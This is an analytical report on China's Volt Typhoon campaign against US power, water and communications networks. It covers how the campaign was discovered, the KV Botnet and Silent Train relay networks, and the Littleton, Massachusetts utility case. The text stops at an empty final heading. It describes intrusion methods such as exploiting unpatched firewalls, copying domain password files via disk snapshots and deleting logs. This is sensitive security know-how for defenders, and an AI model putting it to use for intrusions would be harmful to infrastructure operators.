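# Volt Typhoon and the reading of cyber footholds near AI data centers

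## Why the same access can serve spying or sabotage

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group that broke into the networks of American power, water, transport and communications organizations. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, describes the group's activity as pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access in peacetime so that it can disrupt systems in a later crisis or war. The activity could also be read as espionage, in which an intruder collects information and leaves the system working. Governments tolerate much espionage because they all practice it, but pre-positioning inside a power company looks more like the early part of an attack. Anyone who found an intruder in the power or network supply of an AI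 data center, a site housing large numbers of the chips that train and run AI models, would have to choose between the same two readings.

It is hard to tell whether an intruder plans to spy or to sabotage because both depend on a foothold, meaning unauthorized access kept for later use. A foothold looks much the same for either purpose.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Serious intrusions are long campaigns. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) sets out a model, still used by specialists, of how they unfold at industrial sites. The intruder first studies the target from outside, using search engines, company announcements and the social media profiles of staff. The intruder then gets in, perhaps by emailing a malicious document or by logging in through the company's remote-access service with an employee's stolen password.

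Once inside, the intruder sets up a channel for sending commands, and often several, so that losing one does not end the operation. The intruder then collects more passwords from the first machine, uses them to reach others, copies anything of interest and erases the traces. Little of this requires malware. Assante and Lee give the example of PowerShell, an administrator's tool that comes with Windows and can do most of what an intruder needs. Specialists call the use of such tools "living off the land." It leaves defenders with few foreign files to find and tends to lengthen dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and discovery or removal.

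Assante and Lee classify everything up to this point as activity traditionally called espionage. At a company with only offices, the intrusion could go no further, but a utility also has machinery that an intruder could sabotage.

### From the office network to the control room

Information technology (IT) is a utility's office computing, such as email, files and user accounts. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that control physical equipment, such as breakers, pumps and generators. In an electricity network, operators in a control center use OT to read data from distant sites and send commands back.

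The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes how managing OT differs from managing office IT. Office staff can reboot a misbehaving server, but the operators of a control system may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years. OT components last ten to fifteen, and some whole systems run for more than twenty, so a plant may depend on software its maker no longer repairs. Office security programs put the confidentiality of data first, while OT programs put safety first, then availability, and confidentiality last. People responsible for IT therefore worry mainly about theft and people responsible for OT mainly about interruption, which probably affects how each group interprets an intruder in its own systems.

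OT used to be isolated, running on specialized hardware with its own communication protocols. Companies then connected it to their business systems and gave staff remote access. NIST recommends separating the business and OT networks with firewalls and a buffer network, and using different accounts and passwords for each. If a utility uses the same passwords for both, one stolen from the business side may also give access to the control system. Attackers can also get in through an equipment supplier's maintenance connection.

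An intruder who never moves from the office network to the industrial control network can still learn a lot, because office networks hold much of the information about the industrial process and its engineering, as Assante and Lee point out. Defenders may not see the whole path between the two networks, because separate teams with distinct cultures run them at many small utilities (Niskin 2025, *Webs of Deception*).

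### Where spying and sabotage part

In Assante and Lee's model, an attacker who has reached a control system and wants to do predictable damage with it must next build a capability for that particular installation, test it on similar equipment, and then deliver it and set it off. Knocking a control system out is much easier than making it misbehave in a chosen way, for instance by changing its settings while feeding operators false, normal-looking readings.

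All this extra work mostly does not give a saboteur away, because it happens outside the victim's systems. The attacker develops the weapon from copied files and tests it on equipment bought for the purpose. Only a brazen attacker would experiment on the victim's live system. The common statement that spying and sabotage share every stage but the last is therefore accurate from the victim's point of view, though the saboteur may have done months of additional work.

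Cruder sabotage requires no more access than spying does. Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), points to the attackers who erased data at the oil company Saudi Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company.

What a defender finds early in an intrusion thus fits both spying and sabotage, and the intruder may not have chosen between them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) cites some evidence that the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 had started out spying. Assante and Lee warn that a victim could also mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, since control equipment can be so delicate that merely scanning the network for devices makes communication cards fail.

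### The cybersecurity dilemma

In his book, Buchanan examines how this ambiguity affects relations between governments. He starts from the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbors see a threat and arm in turn, and everybody ends up less safe. *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of the book, traces the idea to John Herz's writings of the 1950s and a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. Jervis thought the situation was most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

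Buchanan argues that computer networks produce a version of this, the cybersecurity dilemma. The argument starts with how much preparation a cyberattack takes. A country can build a missile at home and choose the target later, but a cyber weapon with a precise effect has to fit a particular network, and its builders learn about that network by getting into it. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, would have been useless against North Korean ones. Starting once a crisis has begun is almost certainly too late, so a government that wants the option of disrupting an adversary's systems in a future war must break in well before the war, even if it hopes never to use the access.

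Governments also break into computers to defend themselves. An excerpt from Buchanan's book describes how the US National Security Agency, concerned about a group of Chinese hackers, broke into five of the computers they worked from. It obtained their tools and a list of future targets, both of which American defenders could use to block later intrusions. If the hackers had discovered the break-in, they would have had little reason to think its purpose was defensive.

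An intruder would find it hard to reassure the victim. Admitting to the foothold would invite the victim to remove it. The victim would also have little reason to believe a promise to use it only for collecting intelligence, because the intruder could change purpose later without doing anything the victim would notice. Lucas Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of Buchanan's book, connects this to how states behave in general. Because they cannot rely on a rival's intentions, they judge the rival by what it could do. An intruder could use a foothold in a power company's network to do harm or help do it. In Buchanan's account, the victim's interpretation depends on how far it trusts the intruding country, how critical the network is, and how threatening it considers intrusions in general.

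Buchanan and Cunningham later explained why leaders in a crisis might assume the worst. They may fear losing military systems if they wait, and the crisis itself will seem to confirm that the other side is hostile. Anger makes people more willing to take risks. The technicians who regard such intrusions as routine may not be present when senior officials decide. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) concerns the gravest case, in which a nuclear-armed state mistakes spying for an attack on its deterrent.

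US officials have misread intrusions before. In 1998, during tension with Iraq, intruders got into US military logistics and communications networks, and senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack. The intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Soon afterwards, Russian intruders took information from unclassified American networks, and the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war." Both episodes happened when officials had seen few such cases, and neither led to the use of force.

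### The record of restraint

The main reply to Buchanan is based on that last fact. Jon Lindsay, writing in the roundtable with Nye and colleagues, accepts that victims have trouble telling collection from disruption but doubts that this has major consequences. States that suffered disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns had done nothing, imposed sanctions, or answered covertly and with restraint. Lindsay also questions whether fear leads to escalation, since high stakes can make backing down attractive. An intruder also has reason to hold off, because a failed attack exposes the methods that made the spying possible.

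In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen also found that attacks did not provoke further attacks, based on data on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016. In surveys, Americans were less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Footholds can also go years without being used for disruption. The US government accused Russia in 2018 of penetrating American energy, nuclear, water and aviation systems, among others, yet Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, found no sign that Russia had used that access for disruption, even during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This is reassuring about Russian behavior, but it does not show what the access was for.

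Buchanan conceded in the roundtable that nobody had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but replied that the danger lies in a crisis already under way. There is little evidence on this point. Buchanan and Cunningham observe that no military crisis between great powers had occurred in the two decades before they wrote, and that surveys and simulations with American participants are a poor substitute. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) likewise concludes that the reassuring research has very limited relevance to crises. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) suggest asking how cyber operations escalate under particular political conditions, rather than whether they do.

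The restraint argument seems strong for peacetime but untested for a confrontation between the United States and China. It concerns what victims do when they find an intruder, while Lindsay and Buchanan largely agree on what victims can know at that point.

Rebecca Slayton, another of the roundtable's reviewers, points out that the people who interpret intrusions have incentives of their own. Military agencies that say attackers have the advantage in cyberspace are often also asking for money and authority, and security companies sell more when customers are anxious. Slayton does not accuse them of insincerity, but even sincere interpretations can lean toward alarm.

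### What an analyst can go on

Analysts still sort intrusions by purpose. Lonergan and Poznansky classify one Chinese campaign as spying and another, which used similar techniques, as preparation for conflict. Much of this work depends on attribution, the judgment of who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf, and officials can guess wrong, as they did with the teenagers in 1998. There are roughly seven kinds of evidence about intent.

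- The choice of target can suggest a purpose. Buchanan and Cunningham consider industrial control systems likelier ground for attack preparation than for intelligence gathering, but they allow for exceptions. The operators of Havex, a piece of malware that Assante and Lee use as a case study, spent at least three years collecting information from thousands of industrial sites.

- What the intruder took may be easier to interpret. Diplomatic email is worth having for its own sake, whereas stolen passwords mostly serve to keep and extend access. Engineering files are awkward, because a commercial rival would want them and so would somebody designing an attack.

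- What the intruder left behind weighs heavily if it includes code that can manipulate a specific piece of control equipment, for which a spy has little use. Finding no such code proves less. An intruder living off the land leaves almost nothing, and a saboteur need not bring the weapon in until the day of the attack.

- Behavior over time matters where an intruder stays for months or years. CISA took long quiet periods, broken by fresh thefts of passwords, as a sign that the aim was to hold on to access. A patient spy might behave in much the same way. Small trial attacks would be better evidence of planned disruption.

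- Timing helps in one direction only. An intruder who entered during a crisis or just before it, and who took little trouble to hide, may have meant to use the access at once. An early entry date clears nobody, since preparation for a sophisticated attack has to start months or years ahead.

- The intruder's doctrine, meaning what its armed forces write and how they organize for cyber operations, indicates whether attacks on infrastructure belong to their plans. Buchanan and Cunningham relied on such material for China and called the available sources scarce and imperfect. Doctrine also describes a whole military, any one unit of which may be spying.

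- Intelligence from outside the network includes intercepted messages, human sources and material from the intruder's own computers. Assante and Lee add that a government may notice unusual purchases of control equipment, a hint that someone is testing an attack. Evidence of this kind can come closest to the intention itself. Governments have good reason to keep it secret, so a public assessment may rest on material that its readers cannot examine.

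## Volt Typhoon's intrusions into US infrastructure

Microsoft made the campaign public on May 24, 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). It had found the group in the networks of organizations in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific with large American military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. The victims worked in communications, manufacturing, utilities, transport, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education. Microsoft dated the start of the activity to mid-2021. The intruders had collected passwords and explored networks, but the company reported no disruptions. It judged with moderate confidence that they were working toward the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

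The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint advisory the same day, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for a European database of cyber incidents. In the advisory, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023), the National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners credited private companies with identifying the activity and warned that the group could use the same techniques against other sectors and in other countries.

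Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, later described the discovery to a House committee in the *Joyce Written Statement* (2024). The advisory listed eleven large internet and telecommunications companies as participants in the investigation, and the government had combined their findings with foreign intelligence. Because the companies' evidence is largely public but the intelligence is not, outsiders can check how the group operated more easily than who it worked for. China denies responsibility.

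### How the group got in

The group usually entered through equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, routers and the appliances that let staff log in from home over a virtual private network (VPN). This equipment has to be reachable from the internet, so anybody can look for it. CISA cites industry reports that the group used Shodan, Censys and FOFA, which are search engines for internet-connected devices.

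In 2023 Microsoft traced the intrusions it had seen to Fortinet security devices, but it was still investigating how the group got into them. By February 2024 CISA had named vulnerable products from Fortinet, Ivanti, NETGEAR, Citrix and Cisco. The intruders often used published attack code against flaws that owners had not yet patched. They could also find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about.

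Companies tend to install security software on office computers and servers but not on firewalls, so a firewall break-in can easily go unnoticed. In one case, investigators found evidence of the attack in the crash logs of an unpatched Fortinet firewall. The intruders also took a powerful administrator's account that someone had improperly stored on the device.

### Why the victims did not notice

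Once the group had an administrator's password, it targeted the domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. This server stores all user names and scrambled passwords in a file that Windows locks while the server is running. The intruders got around the lock by using a normal Windows backup function to take a snapshot of the whole disk, then copying the file from the snapshot. They then probably worked out the passwords on their own machines, where the victim could not see them.

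From then on they could sign in as employees do. A defender would see a series of successful logins, perhaps from unfamiliar internet addresses. CISA suspects that in some cases the intruders avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login can set off an alert. To remove the intruders, the victim has to close or change every account they might have stolen, because the group can return through any that is missed. Microsoft warned that after a theft of this kind there could be many such accounts.

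The group also came back for newer passwords. At one organization it probably copied the password file from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it copied the file twice in nine months.

Inside the network, the intruders typed commands by hand and mostly used tools already installed there, a technique known as living off the land. Microsoft saw them adjust and repeat some commands several times, as if experimenting. To catch them, a defender has to notice when an ordinary program behaves unusually, which requires a record of its normal behavior. CISA says many organizations have no such record. The group also deleted selected log entries, so CISA pointed defenders to a less familiar Windows log that can show when someone has copied the password file and keeps its entries longer than the main security log.

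The group made some exceptions to its use of built-in tools. At one organization it installed two disguised copies of Fast Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that opens a hidden channel out of a network. It also used Mimikatz, a well-known tool for extracting passwords. Defenders can search for files like these, but most victims would not have had them on their systems.

The intruders paid particular attention to network administrators, who might detect them. In one compromise they took an administrator's browsing history, then returned about four months later for the browser's saved passwords and the key that decrypts them. CISA thinks they wanted to get into administrators' personal email and to learn of network changes that could end their own access.

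The group also hid where it was connecting from by sending its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. A victim who checked the source of a login would see an ordinary internet connection, often an American one, instead of an address in China. Microsoft added that hijacking routers saved the group the cost of acquiring its own equipment.

In Axios' *China's attacks on U.S. infrastructure aren't going anywhere* (2024), Ben Read, an analyst at the security company Mandiant, said that any skilled hacker could fairly easily do much of what Volt Typhoon did. Other experts in the article thought that the group stood out for its persistence, and that many infrastructure operators lacked the resources to deal with it. Read's assessment seems fair for the activity described in the 2023 and 2024 advisories, apart from the zero-days, but later findings make the group look more skilled.

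### The KV Botnet

Volt Typhoon routed its traffic through the KV Botnet, a network of malware-infected routers under one controller. *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (2024), a Justice Department press release of January 31, describes the US government's operation against the botnet in December 2023. With a court's authorization, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and blocked their communication with the devices that controlled the botnet. Most of the routers were Cisco and NETGEAR models so old that their makers no longer issued security updates.

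The owners had not known about the infection, and the FBI began notifying them, going through their internet providers where it had no contact details. Restarting a router would remove the protection the FBI had added and leave the device open to infection again. The Justice Department urged people to replace the old models.

The operation took away a place where the group hid its traffic. It did not invalidate the stolen passwords or remove any access the group already had inside power and water companies, so the victims had to do that themselves.

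### What investigators found in 2024

On February 7, 2024, a week after the botnet announcement, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and their partners published their second advisory on Volt Typhoon. The agencies had now worked inside victims' networks and confirmed that the group had broken into the IT systems of multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some of these, they saw signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years. That would date the earliest intrusions to around the beginning of 2019, more than two years before the date Microsoft had given.

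The advisory also contained new evidence about OT, most fully in its account of an unnamed water utility. The intruders connected through the utility's VPN with an administrator's credentials and spent nine months moving between servers. They searched and copied files on one, took the network's passwords from another, and reached a third, which managed the utility's virtual machines and was adjacent to its OT.

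On this last server they opened PuTTY, a program administrators use to connect to other machines, and listed its saved connections. The list included water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and network security devices. CISA concluded that the group potentially had access to all of them. It did not report that the intruders opened any of the connections.

At other victims they went further and tried manufacturers' default passwords on OT systems connected to the office network. In some instances the passwords they had stolen from the office network would have let them into OT. In one confirmed case they got into a control system and could have moved to a second. CISA said such access would let them interfere with energy and water controls and with the heating and cooling of server rooms, among other things. At some sites they could also have reached the surveillance cameras.

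The hackers also took diagrams and manuals for OT equipment from one victim's file server. These covered equipment including the supervisory systems operators use to monitor and control a plant, relays, which detect faults on a power line and trip the breakers, and switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits. At another victim, the hackers looked through folders of facilities data, such as construction drawings.

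In the same advisory, CISA agreed with industry reports that the group went quiet after stealing passwords and did not remove data. That may have been its usual practice, but judging by these thefts, it made exceptions for engineering files.

This is strong evidence that the group could get near the controls at some victims and was interested in them, but weaker evidence of what it could have done there. CISA described no disruption and reported no code built to manipulate particular equipment. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, based on who the victims were and how the group behaved.

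### From the botnet to Silent Train

The KV Botnet did not disappear at once. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the telecommunications company Lumen, had helped the government trace it. The group's paper *Silent Train* (2026) mentions a second disruption, which implies that the hackers had tried to get the botnet running again. By then they already had a better covert network. Black Lotus Labs first saw consistent traffic on it in November 2023, shortly before the FBI's operation, and traffic increased after the second disruption.

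The researchers named the new network Silent Train. When Volt Typhoon needs a route to a target, it breaks into a few devices, such as home routers, internet-connected gadgets and company equipment, and links them into a chain that leads there. Zetter (2026) reports that the group uses each chain once, against one target, and then discards it. The hackers often stay inside the target for only a few hours or minutes and erase their traces before they leave.

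Michael Horka, the lead researcher, gave further details in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The group could assemble a new chain in under two minutes, and its sessions lasted about four hours on average. It reserved particular types of device for particular positions in the chain. The FBI was able to clean up the KV Botnet because the same routers stayed in it for some time, but with Silent Train, Horka said, "there isn't one network to take down."

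The group also shifted toward software that administers many other machines. Black Lotus Labs helped uncover four confirmed zero-day campaigns and a fifth likely one, mostly against such software. One confirmed target was Versa Director, which internet providers and managed service providers (companies that run other firms' computer systems) use to control their customers' networks. Kapko names the other three as N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. An intruder who controls such a program may be able to reach every customer managed through it, so a power company that had patched its own firewall could still be exposed through its provider.

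Black Lotus Labs says it notified hundreds of victims over three years. The victims included telecommunications companies, government bodies, defense contractors, satellite operators and universities with military connections, as well as energy, water, rail, shipping and aviation organizations. The most common locations were Hawaii, California and Texas. Zetter quotes Horka as saying the hackers took documents on military operations and network structure, along with credentials for long-term access. These accounts describe a wider range of victims and much more theft than the 2024 advisory does. CISA's investigators had worked mainly at infrastructure companies, which probably explains some of the difference.

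Governments still treat the group as active. CISA and agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries warned on April 23, 2026, about covert networks of hijacked devices and named Volt Typhoon among the groups using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

### VOLTZITE

The most serious recent claims about OT come from Dragos, an industrial security company, and concern a group it calls VOLTZITE. CISA's 2024 advisory treated VOLTZITE as another name for Volt Typhoon, but Dragos wrote in its February 2026 announcement that VOLTZITE "shares technical overlaps" with Volt Typhoon, so its findings may not all concern the same hackers.

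Dragos reported that VOLTZITE had broken into cellular gateways at American pipeline companies. These devices connect remote equipment to the company over the mobile phone network. From the gateways, the intruders moved to engineering workstations, the computers staff use to configure control equipment. They extracted configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which operating conditions would shut down a process.

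On this basis Dragos moved VOLTZITE to the second stage of Assante and Lee's model, in which intruders prepare to attack a particular control system. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, co-wrote the model. Briefly's *China-linked crew embedded in US energy networks* quotes him as saying that VOLTZITE had been "getting inside the control loop," the cycle of measurement and adjustment that regulates a plant. Lee said that the group had continued to embed itself in American utilities during 2025 to keep long-term access.

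If Dragos is right, the hackers have gone further than CISA reported in 2024. The intruders at the water utility had a list of connections to OT, whereas VOLTZITE was inside the machines used to configure OT and was trying to find out what would make the process stop. But Dragos has published less about these cases than CISA did about the water utility, and it has not reported that VOLTZITE shut anything down.

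The company also believes that VOLTZITE gets some of its access from a group it calls SYLVANITE, which breaks in first and then hands over the foothold, according to Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026). This complicates investigations, because the hackers who first broke in may not be the ones who later approach the controls.

### Confirmed victims and estimates

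Nobody has published a full count of the victims. The American agencies wrote of "multiple" organizations in their 2024 advisory but named none. One publicly known victim is a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Investigators were still finding new victims when Joyce left the NSA, according to SC Media's *US’s Volt Typhoon crackdown continues*. They had discovered some intrusions using artificial intelligence and others by scanning for vulnerable equipment.

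A complete search for Volt Typhoon's intrusions is unlikely because there are so many systems to check. Axios noted that the United States has at least 150,000 water systems, run by many operators. CISA found that some victims were small organizations with limited security that provided critical services to larger organizations or important locations.

The hundreds of notifications from Black Lotus Labs are the largest figure for organizations. The researchers mostly observe traffic from outside, which is weaker evidence than an examination of the victim's own computers. Some notifications led to such examinations, which is how investigators found the zero-days. The figure covers every kind of organization, not just utilities, and Horka told Kapko that it was not a complete count.

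Other claims are less certain. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who said that the campaign had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. SecurityScorecard estimated that Volt Typhoon had compromised 30 percent of Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers in 37 days, as reported in Global Security Mag's *Volt Typhoon Compromises 30% of Cisco RV320/325 Devices in 37 Days*. It inferred this from internet traffic and technical clues that Black Lotus Labs had published about a botnet that other hackers also used. Even if the estimate is accurate, it counts routers that the hackers used as cover and doesn't show how many power or water companies they entered.

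The number of routers in the KV Botnet is unclear. The Justice Department counted hundreds in the United States, while Black Lotus Labs refers to thousands. The larger figure may include routers abroad or routers involved in the second disruption.

### Whether the United States evicted the group

In July 2025 Kristina Walter, director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a conference in New York that the Volt Typhoon hackers had "really failed," The Record reported. They had wanted to stay in American networks quietly and for a long time, so that they could disrupt those networks if they needed to, but the NSA, the FBI and private companies had found them.

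Walter was right that the campaign had not stayed secret. The group had kept some of its access for five years without public disclosure, then lost the advantage of surprise. Its victims and their suppliers knew what to look for, and the FBI had dismantled its botnet. Many of the known victims plausibly removed the intruders too, though the agencies have not published figures.

If the claim is about American infrastructure in general, it is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Black Lotus Labs was tracking new intrusions before Walter spoke, and Horka still described the intrusions in the present tense in October 2026. Dragos reported that VOLTZITE kept breaking into utilities through 2025. Both companies sell security services and may benefit from a continuing threat, just as the NSA benefits from a success. But they describe specific methods and targets, while Walter's reported remarks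 include no comparable detail to show that the group had gone.

Most likely, defenders removed Volt Typhoon from many of the places where they found it, while the group kept entering others and perhaps returned to some of the same ones. Black Lotus Labs' findings directly support the account of continued intrusions, but the evidence for the removals is mainly officials' statements.

Nobody outside the group can say whether any of its footholds from before 2023 survive. Searching for them requires records that many operators do not keep. Fewer than 5 percent of the industrial sites that Dragos assessed logged PowerShell activity in enough detail to detect VOLTZITE's techniques, according to an article on longform.social. Silent Train makes the search harder because the hackers may be connected for only a few hours at a time. A utility that checks its network between connections could find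 nobody there even though an intruder still has working passwords.

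## Littleton, Massachusetts: a small utility with an intruder for 300 days

Volt Typhoon's best-documented victim is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a town-owned utility about 30 miles northwest of Boston. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, has described the intrusion to reporters and trade groups, and Dragos (2025) published a case study of its part in the investigation. According to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*, no other utility would talk to the network about being hacked by China.

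The utility sells electricity in Littleton and neighboring Boxborough, which together have about 15,000 residents. In its annual return to the state for 2024, the Town of Littleton listed 7,600 customer meters, 35 employees and a peak demand of just under 40 megawatts. The utility generates no power and takes its electricity from the regional grid at a single substation. Its only high-voltage line is about a hundred yards long.

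### The FBI's call

On the Friday before Thanksgiving week in 2023, an FBI agent phoned Lawler to say that hackers were in the utility's network. The agent asked for a personal email address to send a link to. Lawler later told Jessica Lyons of The Register that he thought the call was a scam, swore at the agent and hung up. He then called the FBI's Boston office, and the same agent answered. Lawler still wouldn't give out his email address and told the FBI to come to the utility on Monday.

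Federal agents came with an unclassified document about Volt Typhoon. Lawler told the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, that the threat became real to him only when he saw logs of the intruders' activity.

The agent had said that Littleton was one of about 200 victims. Lawler told The Register that these were utilities, but the association described them in one article as critical infrastructure entities and in another as New England organizations. The number is therefore not a reliable count of the power companies the group entered.

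### What the investigators found

The hackers came in through a flaw in a FortiGate 300D firewall. Its maker, Fortinet, had released a fix in December 2022, but the contractor responsible for the firewall had not installed it by August 2023. The utility has since fired the contractor. The fix was about two months old when the hackers got in, although Lawler called the flaw a zero-day in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*. The unpatched Fortinet firewall in CISA's advisory was the same model, so its unnamed owner may have been Littleton, though the agency has not confirmed it.

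Littleton had a flat network, one without internal barriers, so anyone with an administrator's password could reach all of it. Office and control-system traffic shared the same network, and staff did not regularly change the passwords for key systems. The hackers installed no malware, according to CBS, and signed in with stolen employee accounts.

Dragos had put sensors on the OT network in August through a government-funded program for small utilities. After the FBI's call, Dragos brought forward the rest of its planned work and found that the intruders had moved between machines "close to the utility's OT" using Windows file sharing and remote desktop, both ordinary office features. Lyons also reports unexpected communications with China, which would be careless for a group that usually hid behind hijacked American routers.

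Miller (2025), in *Patrick Miller Testimony*, went further, telling a congressional commission that the group had infiltrated the OT systems themselves. Miller is a grid security specialist, but Dragos's wording is safer to rely on because Dragos examined the network and, as a seller of OT security, had no reason to play down the danger. On a flat network, however, the group may have been only one login away from the OT systems.

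Dragos told SecurityWeek that the hackers had been inside the utility since February 2023, for more than 300 days (*China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*). Even if they got in on February 1, the FBI called only 289 days later. The total must therefore include some of the weeks after the call, when investigators were watching the hackers, so they went unnoticed for somewhat less than 300 days.

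The company also said that the hackers were seeking OT operating procedures and data on the grid's spatial layout. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* reports that Dragos found evidence of data leaving the network, none of it sensitive customer information. Lawler, however, told Lyons that he "wouldn't say anything related to our substation or our engineering was compromised." Perhaps the hackers failed to get such files, or took procedures but no engineering drawings. Dragos has not published a list of what they took, but it told SecurityWeek that the group had stolen grid-mapping data from many other victims.

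### Getting the intruders out

Federal officials asked Lawler to leave the firewall unpatched so they could study the hackers before removing them, and by December they had added their own sensors. Lawler agreed, but said the request made him more uneasy than anything before it, because the utility would knowingly leave itself open to attack. Officials presumably did not expect the hackers to cut the power that month.

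The surveillance lasted about a month. A week before Christmas, the hackers were off the network and the utility had its patch. The utility then built a new network from scratch, because copying the old one might have carried over a hidden way in. CISA's experts helped separate the important parts from each other, and the work cost more than $50,000. In August 2024, government testers spent three weeks attacking the new defenses and found that they worked.

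### What grid layout data is good for

Utilities keep their maps in a geographic information system (GIS), a database that records where each line, transformer and switch is and what it connects to. Staff use it to send out repair crews and to see which customers will lose power when they switch off a line. An attacker could use it to find the switch that would black out a hospital or pumping station, and to check whether the utility could supply the site by another route. Operating procedures would show the attacker how staff respond to a fault, and so how to slow them down. Dragos said such information could help the group know "exactly where to attack" if it later built a weapon against control systems.

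These files have a less obvious use in ordinary espionage. A foreign manufacturer might want the design of a new turbine, but a map of a town's power lines contains no comparable trade secret. A military planner might want the map for targeting, which comes close to preparing an attack.

This argument is weaker at Littleton than at a large utility. The public annual return shows that one substation feeds the whole system, so an attacker who wanted to black out both towns would hardly need a stolen map. The map would matter more for cutting off a particular customer. Layout data from many utilities would also be more useful than Littleton's alone, because it would show where several small failures might combine into a larger one.

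### Why the hackers might have wanted Littleton

Tim Haugh, a retired general who ran the NSA and US Cyber Command until April 2025, told CBS that the targeted utilities had no economic or intelligence value to China. "The only value would be for use in a crisis or a conflict," he said. Lawler knows of nothing in Littleton that would attract a spy. The utility is not a major supplier to the federal government or a military base.

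Haugh thinks an outage in a place like Littleton would draw American attention and resources home while the United States was trying to respond to a crisis in the Pacific. In the interview transcript reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *China Attacking US Infrastructure*, he adds that three or four other outages at the same time, along with an information campaign, could make the damage seem much larger than it was.

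This is a plausible use for a small utility, but it would apply equally to thousands of other towns, so it doesn't explain why the hackers chose Littleton. Haugh and Dragos also described the hackers' behavior differently. Haugh said they lay dormant and spent no further time collecting intelligence, while Dragos said they were collecting data on the grid. Both took the behavior they described as a sign of preparation for a crisis. The two may have had different victims in mind, but if both behaviors count as evidence of planned disruption, it is hard to say what behavior would count against it.

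Lawler offers a less alarming explanation, "we had a hole and they found it." Haugh believes that China scans millions of American devices every day, and a search for unpatched Fortinet firewalls would have found Littleton's even if no one in China had heard of the town. Opportunism probably explains how the utility became a victim. It explains less well why the hackers stayed for ten months and moved toward the control systems, although keeping a working password takes almost no effort.

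The intruders may also have been practicing, though no public evidence from Littleton supports this. Littleton's flat network and small staff would have suited a trainee, and the group had seemed to experiment with commands elsewhere. Practicing on a utility's network would be useful mainly to somebody who expected to break into more utilities, so it would not make the group's purpose harmless.

A third possibility is that Littleton, like some of the group's other small victims, interested the hackers because it served a larger organization. Lawler says the utility has no access to large critical infrastructure, but it does have business customers. In 2024 it sold about 29,000 kilowatt-hours per meter, nearly three times what a typical American home uses, so companies must use a large share of its power. None of the public accounts mentions whether the hackers were interested in any of these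 companies.

Lawler has given different accounts of the intrusion's purpose. In March 2025 he told Lyons that he could think of no purpose except reconnaissance and espionage. He later told Boston 25 News that it was an attack "for some event in the future," which is closer to the government's view.

Taken alone, the case moderately supports the pre-positioning reading. The best evidence is that the utility had nothing worth spying on, though the intruder may simply have been opportunistic, which is the main reason for caution. A utility serving an AI data center wouldn't offer the same evidence, because a spy would have an obvious reason to be interested in it.

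### Whether the intruders could have cut the power

Nobody has publicly reported that the hackers logged in to a control computer at Littleton, sent a command to any equipment or left code behind. CBS reported that investigators caught them before they had "operational control." At the water treatment plant, Lawler agreed with his interviewer that anyone who controlled the chemical tanks could poison the water, but the hackers are not known to have had that control.

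The hackers may still have been close to the plant's controls. Lawler said that computers control all of the plant remotely, and an administrator's password gave access to the whole network. If the control software accepted the same password, an intruder might have been able to open a breaker much as an operator would. If it required a separate login, or if staff could override commands by hand, the hackers might have been able to do little. Public accounts do not settle these points. The American Public Power Association wrote that the intrusion posed no immediate threat to the utility's operating systems, but gave no technical details. Dragos told The Record that it was withholding a good deal of information because of continuing law enforcement work.

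### How the intrusion came to light

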